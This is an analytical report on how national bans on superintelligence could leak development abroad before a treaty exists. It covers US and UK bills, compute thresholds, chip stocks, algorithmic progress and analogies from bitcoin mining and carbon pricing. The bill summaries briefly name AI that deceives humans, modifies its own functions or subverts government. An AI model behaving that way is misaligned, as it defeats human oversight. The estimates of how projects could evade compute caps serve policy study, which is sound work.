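# Regulatory arbitrage between national AI bans and a global treaty

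## National bans first, a treaty later

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in most cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies have made it a goal, and some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban it. They argue that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control, and that a system built in one country would endanger people everywhere. If they are right, only a worldwide ban would be enough. That requires a treaty, and treaties take years to negotiate, so several plans begin with a national ban, which a single legislature can pass by itself. Other countries then pass their own bans, and governments agree on common rules later.

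If national bans come before a treaty, there will be a transition in which at least one ban is in force but no global regime is. During that time, the same project could lead to a prison sentence in one country and attract new investment in another. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under the law of a more permissive country. Firms have long done this with taxes and banking rules. An AI developer could do it by moving its headquarters, its staff, or just the place where its computers run. As of December 2026, no ban on superintelligence is in force anywhere, so the evidence on how much AI development would move comes from draft laws, export controls on AI chips, and bans on other activities.

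### Computing power as the yardstick

A ban on superintelligence has to stop the work before anyone completes it, so in practice it has to restrict frontier development, meaning training and research that aim to produce AI systems that match or surpass the best existing ones. In training, computers adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until the model performs well. This requires compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

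Developers measure a training run by its total number of FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 10^15 FLOPs a second in training. Ten thousand H100s working at half that rate would pass 10^25 FLOPs in a little over three weeks.

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a legal restriction applies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. This makes compute easier to regulate than dangerous abilities, which nobody can reliably predict before a training run. But a fixed threshold becomes too lenient as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better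 algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 10^24 in two years, and a law with a threshold of 10^25 would no longer restrict it.

### Two phased plans

In 2024, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path*, a phased plan that starts with national measures and later moves to an international agreement. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions to prevent the development of AI nobody can control, aiming to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, "Stability", they create international institutions so that these controls survive geopolitical rivalry and rogue projects by states or private groups. Phase 2, "Flourishing", covers the science of measuring intelligence,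 engineering that makes AI safe by design, and eventually powerful AI that stays under human control. One early reader objected that monitoring large data centres does little to stop improvements in algorithms, which also cause compute thresholds to become outdated.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, published a proposed agreement to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. By the rough figures above, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to reach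 the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. Members would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and would use export controls, sanctions and if necessary stronger means against projects outside the coalition. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, so they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency between governments and moving to the full agreement in stages.

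The plans leave the gap in different places. Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* consists of measures that each country takes at home, so the design includes a transition. Phase 0's 20-year aim is also in tension with the reason for Phase 1, which is that national measures could collapse under rivalry. Scher and colleagues have little confidence in a halt by one country and start with diplomacy instead. The gap in their plan is mainly between the coalition and states that have not joined.

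### The American and British bills

Two bills introduced in September 2026 come closest to a national first stage. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the ban covers building or deploying a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, including systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

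The pause would affect companies sooner, because it applies to work they can already do. It would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, after which any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The pause has no fixed end date, so a president who neglected the department would prolong it. The 10^25 threshold is ten times the one in the MIRI draft. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations according to Scher and colleagues, so both would exceed the MIRI limit but fall below the American one.

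Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Individuals who violate or try to circumvent the bans and the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

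The bill would commit the United States to seek a ban in the rest of the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The goal is to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world", according to the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress or win the support of a president who has resisted calls for more oversight. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Sanders also sponsored the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a March bill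 that would halt the construction of new data centres.

Two weeks earlier, on 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Britain. ControlAI wrote the bill and, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state, without mentioning human intelligence. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage national security through its ability to neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft contains no compute threshold, but it would require the government to designate compute as a "precursor resource". Suppliers that ministers choose to regulate would have to record who uses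 their chips, how much and for what purpose.

The draft's offences also cover work on systems far less capable than superintelligence. Developing superintelligence, whether intentionally or recklessly, would be a crime, and so would deploying or operating it. The draft treats work designed to materially improve certain "precursor skills" as helping to develop superintelligence. Those skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies, each with little human direction. Intentional work on automated AI research, in which AI systems largely carry out AI research and development, would also be an offence. These offences could plausibly cover a good deal of what frontier developers do today, which gives those developers a reason to consider leaving long before anyone approaches superintelligence.

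Under the draft, individuals could face up to life imprisonment. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would order model weights, code and hardware to be forfeited and normally destroyed. The prohibitions bind the Crown, so a British government could not run such a project itself. They apply only to activities in the United Kingdom.

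The draft also requires ministers to seek a worldwide prohibition and to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on it in each half of the year. But the ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, and the American pause would begin immediately. Neither start date depends on a participation threshold, a clause that brings commitments into force only when enough specified countries have joined.

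Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench member make a short case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support, which this one lacks. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill has not become law, and its second reading, normally the first full debate, was due on 13 November.

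*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was exploring narrower measures targeted at national security risks. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing from October, notes that ministers have not introduced even the milder step Labour promised in 2024, binding regulation of the most powerful models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps in British AI safeguards.

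### Where international talks stand

A treaty is further off than either bill. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. President Xi Jinping of China made a state visit to Washington the same week, and Sanders urged Trump to use it to seek limits on AI, including a ban on superintelligence. The visit produced a more modest result, with Washington announcing regular talks and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

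Trump and Xi took up the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control.

Britain, which holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, has made the most concrete proposal. The letter to Burnham had asked for a worldwide ban. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, he instead proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Governments could sign the compact and still let their companies train larger models. No government has publicly opened negotiations on a ban, so a country that adopted one in 2027 would have to expect the transition to take years.

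### Moving, growing and carrying on

The usual objection to acting first is that other countries will not stop if one does. Casar acknowledged this when presenting the American bill: Roll Call reported that some people, including in the technology industry, reject a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The objection conflates three different things that could happen after a ban.

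A company that can no longer train its next model at home might take the project to a country without a ban, by relocating its people, its legal seat or its computing. This is regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense.

A ban might also cause activity to grow elsewhere even if no developer moves. Customers who cannot get a better model from the banned companies could turn to a foreign competitor, and investors could follow them. Chips that the banned companies would have bought would go to other buyers, perhaps at lower prices. No one would have evaded any law. Economists use the word leakage for restricted activity that a ban causes to appear or grow outside its reach, whether a developer moves or a competitor expands.

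Finally, rival programmes might carry on. If a Chinese company already planned to train a larger model next year and does so, this is not leakage, because the ban did not cause it.

Suppose that without a ban, developers in country A would use 100 units of compute for frontier training next year and developers in country B would use 40. Country A passes a ban. One of its companies moves to country C and uses 10 units there, the others stop, and country B's developers expand to 55. Frontier training worldwide falls from 140 units to 65. Of those 65, 10 come from arbitrage, 15 from growth that the ban caused, and 40 from work that would have happened anyway. Leakage is therefore 25 units. Counting all 65 would greatly overstate it, and counting only the 10 that moved would make the ban look much more protective than it is.

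Whether such a ban has worked depends on its purpose. If the aim is to reduce the total amount of dangerous work, a fall from 140 to 65 is a large success. If the aim is that nobody builds superintelligence, the total matters less than how soon the fastest remaining project could build it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up with the American frontier in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, and catching up with the frontier is not the same as reaching superintelligence. But they concern only rivals that carry on, so the six-month lead could disappear even if no company relocated.

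Leakage could shorten that time, but the amount of compute that moves is a poor measure of the effect. The 10 units that left country A might do more harm than the 15 that country B added if the company that moved was the leader and took its methods and model weights along, because it would not need to catch up.

The remedies also differ. A country can write laws that apply to its own companies and citizens abroad. It can restrict the chips it exports, which may slow foreign competitors whether or not the ban helped them to grow. It cannot legislate for a rival government's programme, so there it has to rely on agreement or pressure. Casar answered the objection by saying that letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is an argument for binding rules over voluntary ones, but it does not address where the work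 would go once the rules were in force.

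## How to estimate the size of the leakage

### The leakage rate

Economists who study climate policy have a standard measure of leakage. When one country taxes carbon emissions, some steel and cement production may shift to countries without the tax. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions elsewhere that the policy causes, divided by the reduction at home. For an AI ban, the equivalent is:

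leakage rate = increase in frontier training outside that the ban causes ÷ reduction inside

In the example of countries A, B and C, the ban cut frontier training in country A from 100 units of compute to none. It also increased training by 10 units in country C and 15 in country B, so the leakage rate was 25 ÷ 100, or 25%. At 100%, a ban would move training elsewhere without reducing the worldwide total, and above 100% it would increase that total. The rate can be negative if a ban leads people it doesn't cover to do less training.

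The 40 units that country B would have used anyway do not count as leakage, but nobody can observe what it would have used without the ban. Suppose country B used 30 units in the year before the ban. Someone who compared the two years would see a rise from 30 to 55, attribute all 25 units to the ban, add the 10 in country C and arrive at a leakage rate of 35%. With AI the mistake could be much larger, because frontier training grows quickly with or without a ban. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year.

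The leakage rate works well for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. It can mislead when a single project could cause the harm. For example, two bans might each remove 100 units of frontier training, in a world where the largest developer outside the ban uses 40. After the first ban, 30 start-ups abroad add one unit each. After the second, the largest outside developer goes from 40 units to 50 and nobody else adds any. The leakage rate is 30% for the first ban and 10% for the second, but only the second strengthens the largest outside developer.

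Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chips, arguing that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that enough untracked chips for one large training run could undermine a system of restraint, even if governments could easily track most others. Barnett adds that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, it matters little that the project was a small part of worldwide activity.

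### Time to a threshold

A more useful measure for a superintelligence ban is the time an outside project would need to complete a training run of a given size:

days = threshold ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

An H100-equivalent is a unit for counting AI chips by their performance relative to one Nvidia H100. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves in practice. With a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations in a day (86,400 seconds). 100,000 of them perform about 3.5 × 10^24 a day, so they would take about three days to reach 10^25.

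| H100-equivalents | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The lowest threshold, 10^24 FLOP, is the training cap in the MIRI agreement. A company in a country outside the agreement could exceed it in about seven hours with 100,000 chips, or in a month with 1,000. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they would let members change it.

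The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill starts at 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to presume that a model poses a "systemic risk", and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26. The *International AI Safety Report* judges that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 already. An outside project would thus need at least ten times the bill's threshold to match those runs, unless it used better methods.

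The speed and utilisation are round-number assumptions. Scher and colleagues assumed 50% utilisation when they estimated training costs, which would shorten every time in the table by a fifth. A bigger simplification is that the formula covers only the final training run. Developers also use compute for experiments and failed attempts, and they need data, electricity and skilled staff. The chips must also work together, which usually means putting them in one place with very fast connections. Barnett warns that better methods of distributed training could let a developer combine many small clusters instead.

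For these reasons, a real project would probably take longer than the table suggests to complete a run of a given size. But it might not need a run that large. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that developers also improve results through "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while it works on an answer. A threshold that counts only training operations would exclude this computation, so a project could stay below the limit and still produce a system the law was meant to prevent.

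### How better algorithms shorten the time

Developers need fewer operations each year to train a model of a given ability. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. Chips also become cheaper. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), each dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations as it did the year before.

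The threefold yearly reduction in compute that Scher and colleagues use goes back to a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that paper found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3.

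Newer estimates tend to be higher but have wider ranges. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated a sixfold reduction a year, with results from 1 to 50 across model families. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, gave a best guess of tenfold and an 80% probability that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* focuses on how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. This is the relevant rate for an outside project trying to catch up with a halted leader. The 60 in the title is a weighted average across ability levels, and the median was 16. The paper's forecast for the following year was about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Barnett's August 2026 review of the evidence still gave a range of 3 to 60.

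These ranges are wide because the data are poor. Companies often do not publish how much compute they used, and models become too capable for the tests used to compare them. Most estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports a criticism that dropping this assumption could lower one of its growth rate estimates by up to a factor of nine.

This uncertainty matters more than the exact speed of a chip. Take a model that requires 10^27 operations today and an outside project with 1,000 H100-equivalents. The project would need 79 years to train it. If it waited two years for better methods and then started, it would need:

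- about 20 years, if requirements fell by half each year
- about 9 years, if they fell threefold
- about 290 days, if they fell tenfold
- about 12 days, if they fell fiftyfold

Small projects may gain less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs at different scales and found that the compute savings grow with the size of the training run. At 10^16 operations, ten years of progress might have reduced the required compute by a factor of only about 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000. If the same pattern holds for much larger runs, a developer with few chips would benefit less from new methods than the industry-wide rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a millionth of the MIRI cap, so applying the pattern to those larger runs is a considerable extrapolation.

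### What each ban would leave outside

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* introduced estimates, based mainly on customs records, of where AI chips end up. By these estimates, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

Converting these shares into chips requires an estimate of the world total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Figures for Britain are much less reliable. Voronoi, a data-visualisation site, lists 120,000 H100-equivalents there, or 0.7% of Stanford HAI's total. But Voronoi's figures for the top ten countries add up to 79 million, more than four times Stanford HAI's estimate for the whole world, so its British figure is accurate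 to an order of magnitude at best. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all of Europe will have about 5% of the world's compute in 2031, which also suggests that Britain's share is small. The table below assumes it is 1%.

| Territory with a ban | Share of compute outside | H100-equivalents outside | Time for 1% of the outside chips to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | about 99% | about 17 million | 17 days |
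| United States | 28% | 4.8 million | 60 days |
| United States and China | 18% | 3.1 million | 94 days |

The last column assumes that one project could obtain 1% of the chips outside the ban. A British ban would leave out nearly all the world's chips and all the leading American companies, some of which have far more than 1%. A joint American and Chinese ban would cover 82% of the world's compute, but the time a project with 1% of the rest would need to reach 10^26 operations would only rise from 17 days to 94. Even a ban covering 99% would leave about 171,000 H100-equivalents, and a single project that obtained all of them could reach 10^26 operations in 17 days.

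A wide ban would help a great deal. It would halt the companies that now have the most capable models, and the chips outside the ban would belong to many owners who might never combine them. But even a ban covering most of the world's compute could leave enough chips for a large training run, because 100,000 H100-equivalents are only about 0.6% of the total.

A ban causes leakage when it leads the owners of these outside chips to switch to frontier training, or leads more chips to go abroad. Most of the outside chips are not leakage, because they are there already and many run existing models for customers. A ban that covered only training might have a limited effect on chip sales, since American data centres would still need chips to run existing models. But a small diversion could be enough for a frontier project. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI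 chips that Google designs, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. One-twentieth of that would give a project 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The table also assumes a fixed stock of chips, although Stanford HAI found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the stock outside a joint ban tripled and its distribution stayed the same, the 94 days would shrink to about 31, not counting any improvement in algorithms.

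National totals also leave out the size of individual sites and who controls the chips, both of which affect the result. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it abroad. An American ban that also applied to their foreign data centres would leave less than 28% outside the ban. However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that the location of a supercomputer does not determine who uses it, because many customers rent computing power from other countries.

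### When followers depend on the leader

A ban could also slow developers outside it. Followers read the leader's papers, hire its former staff and train smaller models on its models' output. If the leader stops, they will eventually have nothing new to learn from it. Suppose a ban reduces progress in country A by 10 points on some scale of ability, and progress in country B falls from 6 points to 4 as a result. The leakage rate is then −2 ÷ 10, or −20%.

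Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a model of how this might happen. A follower advances partly through its own research, at speed a, and partly through diffusion, meaning that it adopts knowledge the leader already has. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap between them each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months, where u = δG ÷ a

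The ratio u is the amount the follower learns from the leader divided by the amount it discovers by itself. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn from the leader, so the follower slows down. Gan considers a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. In the simple version of the model, this requires a u of about 3.9, which means that diffusion from the leader accounts for 80% of the follower's initial progress. The follower would close about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. By the time it caught up, it would be moving at a fifth of its original speed. A fuller version, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives a diffusion share of 81%.

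Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American halt, but they leave out this effect. If Gan is right, the United States would have 12 months. But Gan took that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and used it as an input to calculate how much diffusion it would imply. If the lead were eight months and the catch-up time still 12, the diffusion share would be 58%. If the follower needed only six months to make up a six-month lead, the share would be zero. The model therefore explains how negative leakage could work but doesn't show that it would occur.

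A ban that sent chips, staff and investment to a follower might speed it up overall, even while cutting off the supply of new ideas. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The sign of the leakage could also depend on the unit of measurement. Frontier developers outside the ban might use more compute than before but progress more slowly, because they would have to discover more by themselves.

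Other governments' decisions could produce negative leakage as well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country and a follower that each choose whether to race or pause, depending on how bad they think losing control of AI would be. Each has a lower threshold of concern, past which it would pause if its rival also paused, and a higher one, past which it would pause even if its rival kept racing. A follower between the two thresholds would copy the leader, so a ban in the leading country would lead it to pause too. A follower below both would see the leader's pause as a chance to catch up. The model does not show which of these cases fits any actual government.

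### Known inputs and missing ones

The compute thresholds are exact, since they come from the texts of laws, bills and draft agreements. Estimates of chip stocks and their locations rest on trade records, financial reports and company disclosures, which miss some chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all Chinese compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress also use data on real models, but they depend heavily on the statistical method. The 40% utilisation, the 1% share for a single outside project and Gan's 12-month catch-up time are assumptions.

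The most important input to the leakage rate is how much more frontier training people outside a ban would do because of it, and nobody appears to have published a forecast of this for an AI ban. Gan comes closest, but estimates how long a follower would take to catch up rather than how much work would move. Companies have claimed in general terms that work would move. OpenAI, for example, has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Turning that warning into a leakage rate would require estimates of how many projects would leave, how much compute they could obtain abroad, and how much foreign competitors would expand. So far, researchers have measured such responses only for restrictions on other activities.

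## What happened when other activities were banned in one place first

Of the activities banned in one country while still allowed in others, bitcoin mining is physically the most similar to frontier AI training. Both consist of running many specialised chips, preferably where electricity is cheap. China banned mining in 2021, and public data show fairly well where it went.

### Bitcoin mining in China

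Miners run machines that guess numbers until one guess passes a test, and whoever finds it first earns new bitcoins. They measure guessing speed, called the hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is 10^18 guesses.

China's share of Bitcoin mining was already shrinking before the ban. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* put it at 75.5% of the world's hashrate in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. In May 2021 Chinese miners still contributed 70.9 EH/s, according to *The Great Mining Migration* (2021), on DSHR's Blog. The government imposed its ban in June, and the University of Cambridge's map of Bitcoin mining showed none in China for July and August. Miners had shipped machines abroad in containers, mostly to the United States, Kazakhstan and Canada.

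The first four rows of the table below are Cambridge estimates. The last row is from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which uses a different method.

| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | about 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% | about 1.6% |

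Rauchs (2021) reported in *Geographic shift* that the global Bitcoin hashrate fell 38% in June 2021, a drop close to China's entire share. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the hashrate hit its low of 57 EH/s on 27 June, had almost fully recovered by late December, and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022.

Bitcoin's design helped the recovery. The network pays out a nearly fixed number of coins a day, however many machines compete for them. After 38% of the world's mining capacity shut down, each remaining machine could expect to earn about 60% more coins, so miners elsewhere had a reason to expand even if no Chinese machines reached them.

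A simple before-and-after comparison gives very different leakage rates depending on when it ends. The Cambridge figures imply that mining outside China grew from about 90 EH/s in May 2021 to 121 EH/s in August, an increase equal to 43% of the 70.9 EH/s that China had apparently lost. By January 2022, mining outside China had reached about 148 EH/s and mining in China had recovered to about 40 EH/s, which would put the leakage rate at over 180%.

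Much of that growth would have happened anyway. American miners had already expanded from 15.7 to 26.2 EH/s between January and June 2021. At that pace they would have reached about 41 by January 2022, but they reached 71. The extra 30 EH/s nearly equals China's net loss of 31, which suggests that leakage was very high, perhaps close to complete, within eight months. This estimate is crude because it ignores machines that American miners had ordered before the ban and changes in the bitcoin price.

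The map can also put miners in the wrong country, a weakness that matters for any ban on computing. According to the centre's *Methodology*, the map relies on a few mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines and share the proceeds, to report which countries their members' internet addresses belong to. These members account for only 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate, and the centre extrapolates from them to everybody else. A miner who connects through a proxy or a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another place, appears in the wrong country. In August 2021 the map gave Ireland and Germany more than 4% each, although Rauchs knew of little or no evidence that mining was growing there.

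China's recorded share of Bitcoin mining rose from zero in August 2021 to 22% of the world total, or 30.5 EH/s, in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden facilities in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many miners had stayed in China and made their operations appear to be abroad, then grew confident enough to use nearby proxies, which reduced their earnings less. If so, the zero recorded for July and August was wrong, and some of the apparent growth abroad that summer was mining in China.

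The 38% fall in June is more reliable, because analysts infer the global hashrate from how fast the network solves its puzzles, without needing to know where the machines are. Most Chinese miners probably did switch off, and some then restarted in secret.

The covert industry has survived. Philpot estimates that China had about 115 EH/s in mid-2026, more than before the ban, although machines have become much faster and the worldwide total has grown to 940 EH/s. This estimate depends less on internet addresses because, according to *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Hashrate Index combines pool data with information on hardware sales and the software that machines run. In Venezuela, which reaffirmed its own ban in May 2026, mining grew by about 20% in a quarter. Philpot attributes this to the Venezuelan state doing most of the mining itself while enforcing the ban against private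 miners.

An AI developer would find it harder than a bitcoin miner to hide or move. Each mining machine works by itself, needs little bandwidth and can stop at any moment, so a miner can scatter machines over many small sites. Frontier training normally needs thousands of chips in one place. Running a finished model does not, so China's experience is more worrying for bans on running models. If a large country with extensive control over its economy could not find all its bitcoin miners, it might also miss small groups running a banned model.

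### Carbon prices in Europe

Since 2005, the European Union has priced industrial carbon emissions through a trading system that requires firms to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Economists worried from the start that factories would leave. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) is a meta-analysis of 310 forecasts from 25 studies. Forecast leakage rates for carbon pricing, meaning the share of emissions cuts offset by increases elsewhere, have typically averaged around 15%.

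*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a newer review covering trading systems worldwide, found a higher average. Leakage rates in 25 modelling studies ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than models of single industries or energy markets. Forecast leakage also fell by nearly 5 percentage points for each additional 10% of the world's emissions that the policy covered. In one study, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts.

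Studies done afterwards mostly found less leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade and found no statistically significant effect. They also found no good evidence that multinational companies had shifted emissions from their European plants to plants outside the EU. In Japan, companies under the Tokyo and Saitama trading systems also cut emissions at facilities the rules did not cover, which is called negative leakage.

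Investment was the exception. Chen and colleagues pooled four studies of European and Chinese emissions trading systems and found that the systems clearly led firms to put new subsidiaries and capacity in places without a carbon price. The effect was stronger in industries that trade a lot, need less capital or can easily relocate.

The forecasts and the later studies differ partly because European industry paid less than modelers assumed. In the early phases, the EU gave vulnerable industries many of their permits for free, so these industries had little reason to leave. Recessions and electricity prices also affected trade more than the permits did, which makes a small effect from the permits hard to detect.

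Models also measure something different from studies that compare trade statistics or company accounts. A model can include the effect of Europe burning less coal and gas, which makes fuel cheaper and leads other countries to burn more. Comparisons of trade statistics or company accounts cannot detect this effect. But many models assume that capital stays in its country, which rules out leakage through investment moving abroad, the kind for which the evidence is best.

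The lack of trade leakage under carbon pricing is only weak evidence that AI development would not move abroad under a national ban. A carbon price adds to a factory's costs, whereas a ban ends the activity altogether. No government has offered frontier AI developers anything like the free carbon permits that encourage factories to stay.

The finding on investment is more relevant, because most of the AI chips that will matter have yet to be installed. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Stanford HAI measured, chips bought over the next two years would make up about 90% of the stock by the end of that period. A ban could send many of those new chips to other countries even if no existing data centre moved. Like fuel, chips could also become cheaper elsewhere, because banned developers would no longer buy them.

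### American limits on stem cell funding

Scientists respond to restrictions differently than manufacturers do. One example is the US restriction on funding for research with embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, and deriving them meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support work only on cell lines that already existed. This was much weaker than a ban, because scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in 2009.

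Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, identified 132 papers published by the end of 2004 that used human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, American output lagged clearly behind that of other countries. But American groups did not seem to avoid the field. Of the 74 institutions that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004, 32 were American.

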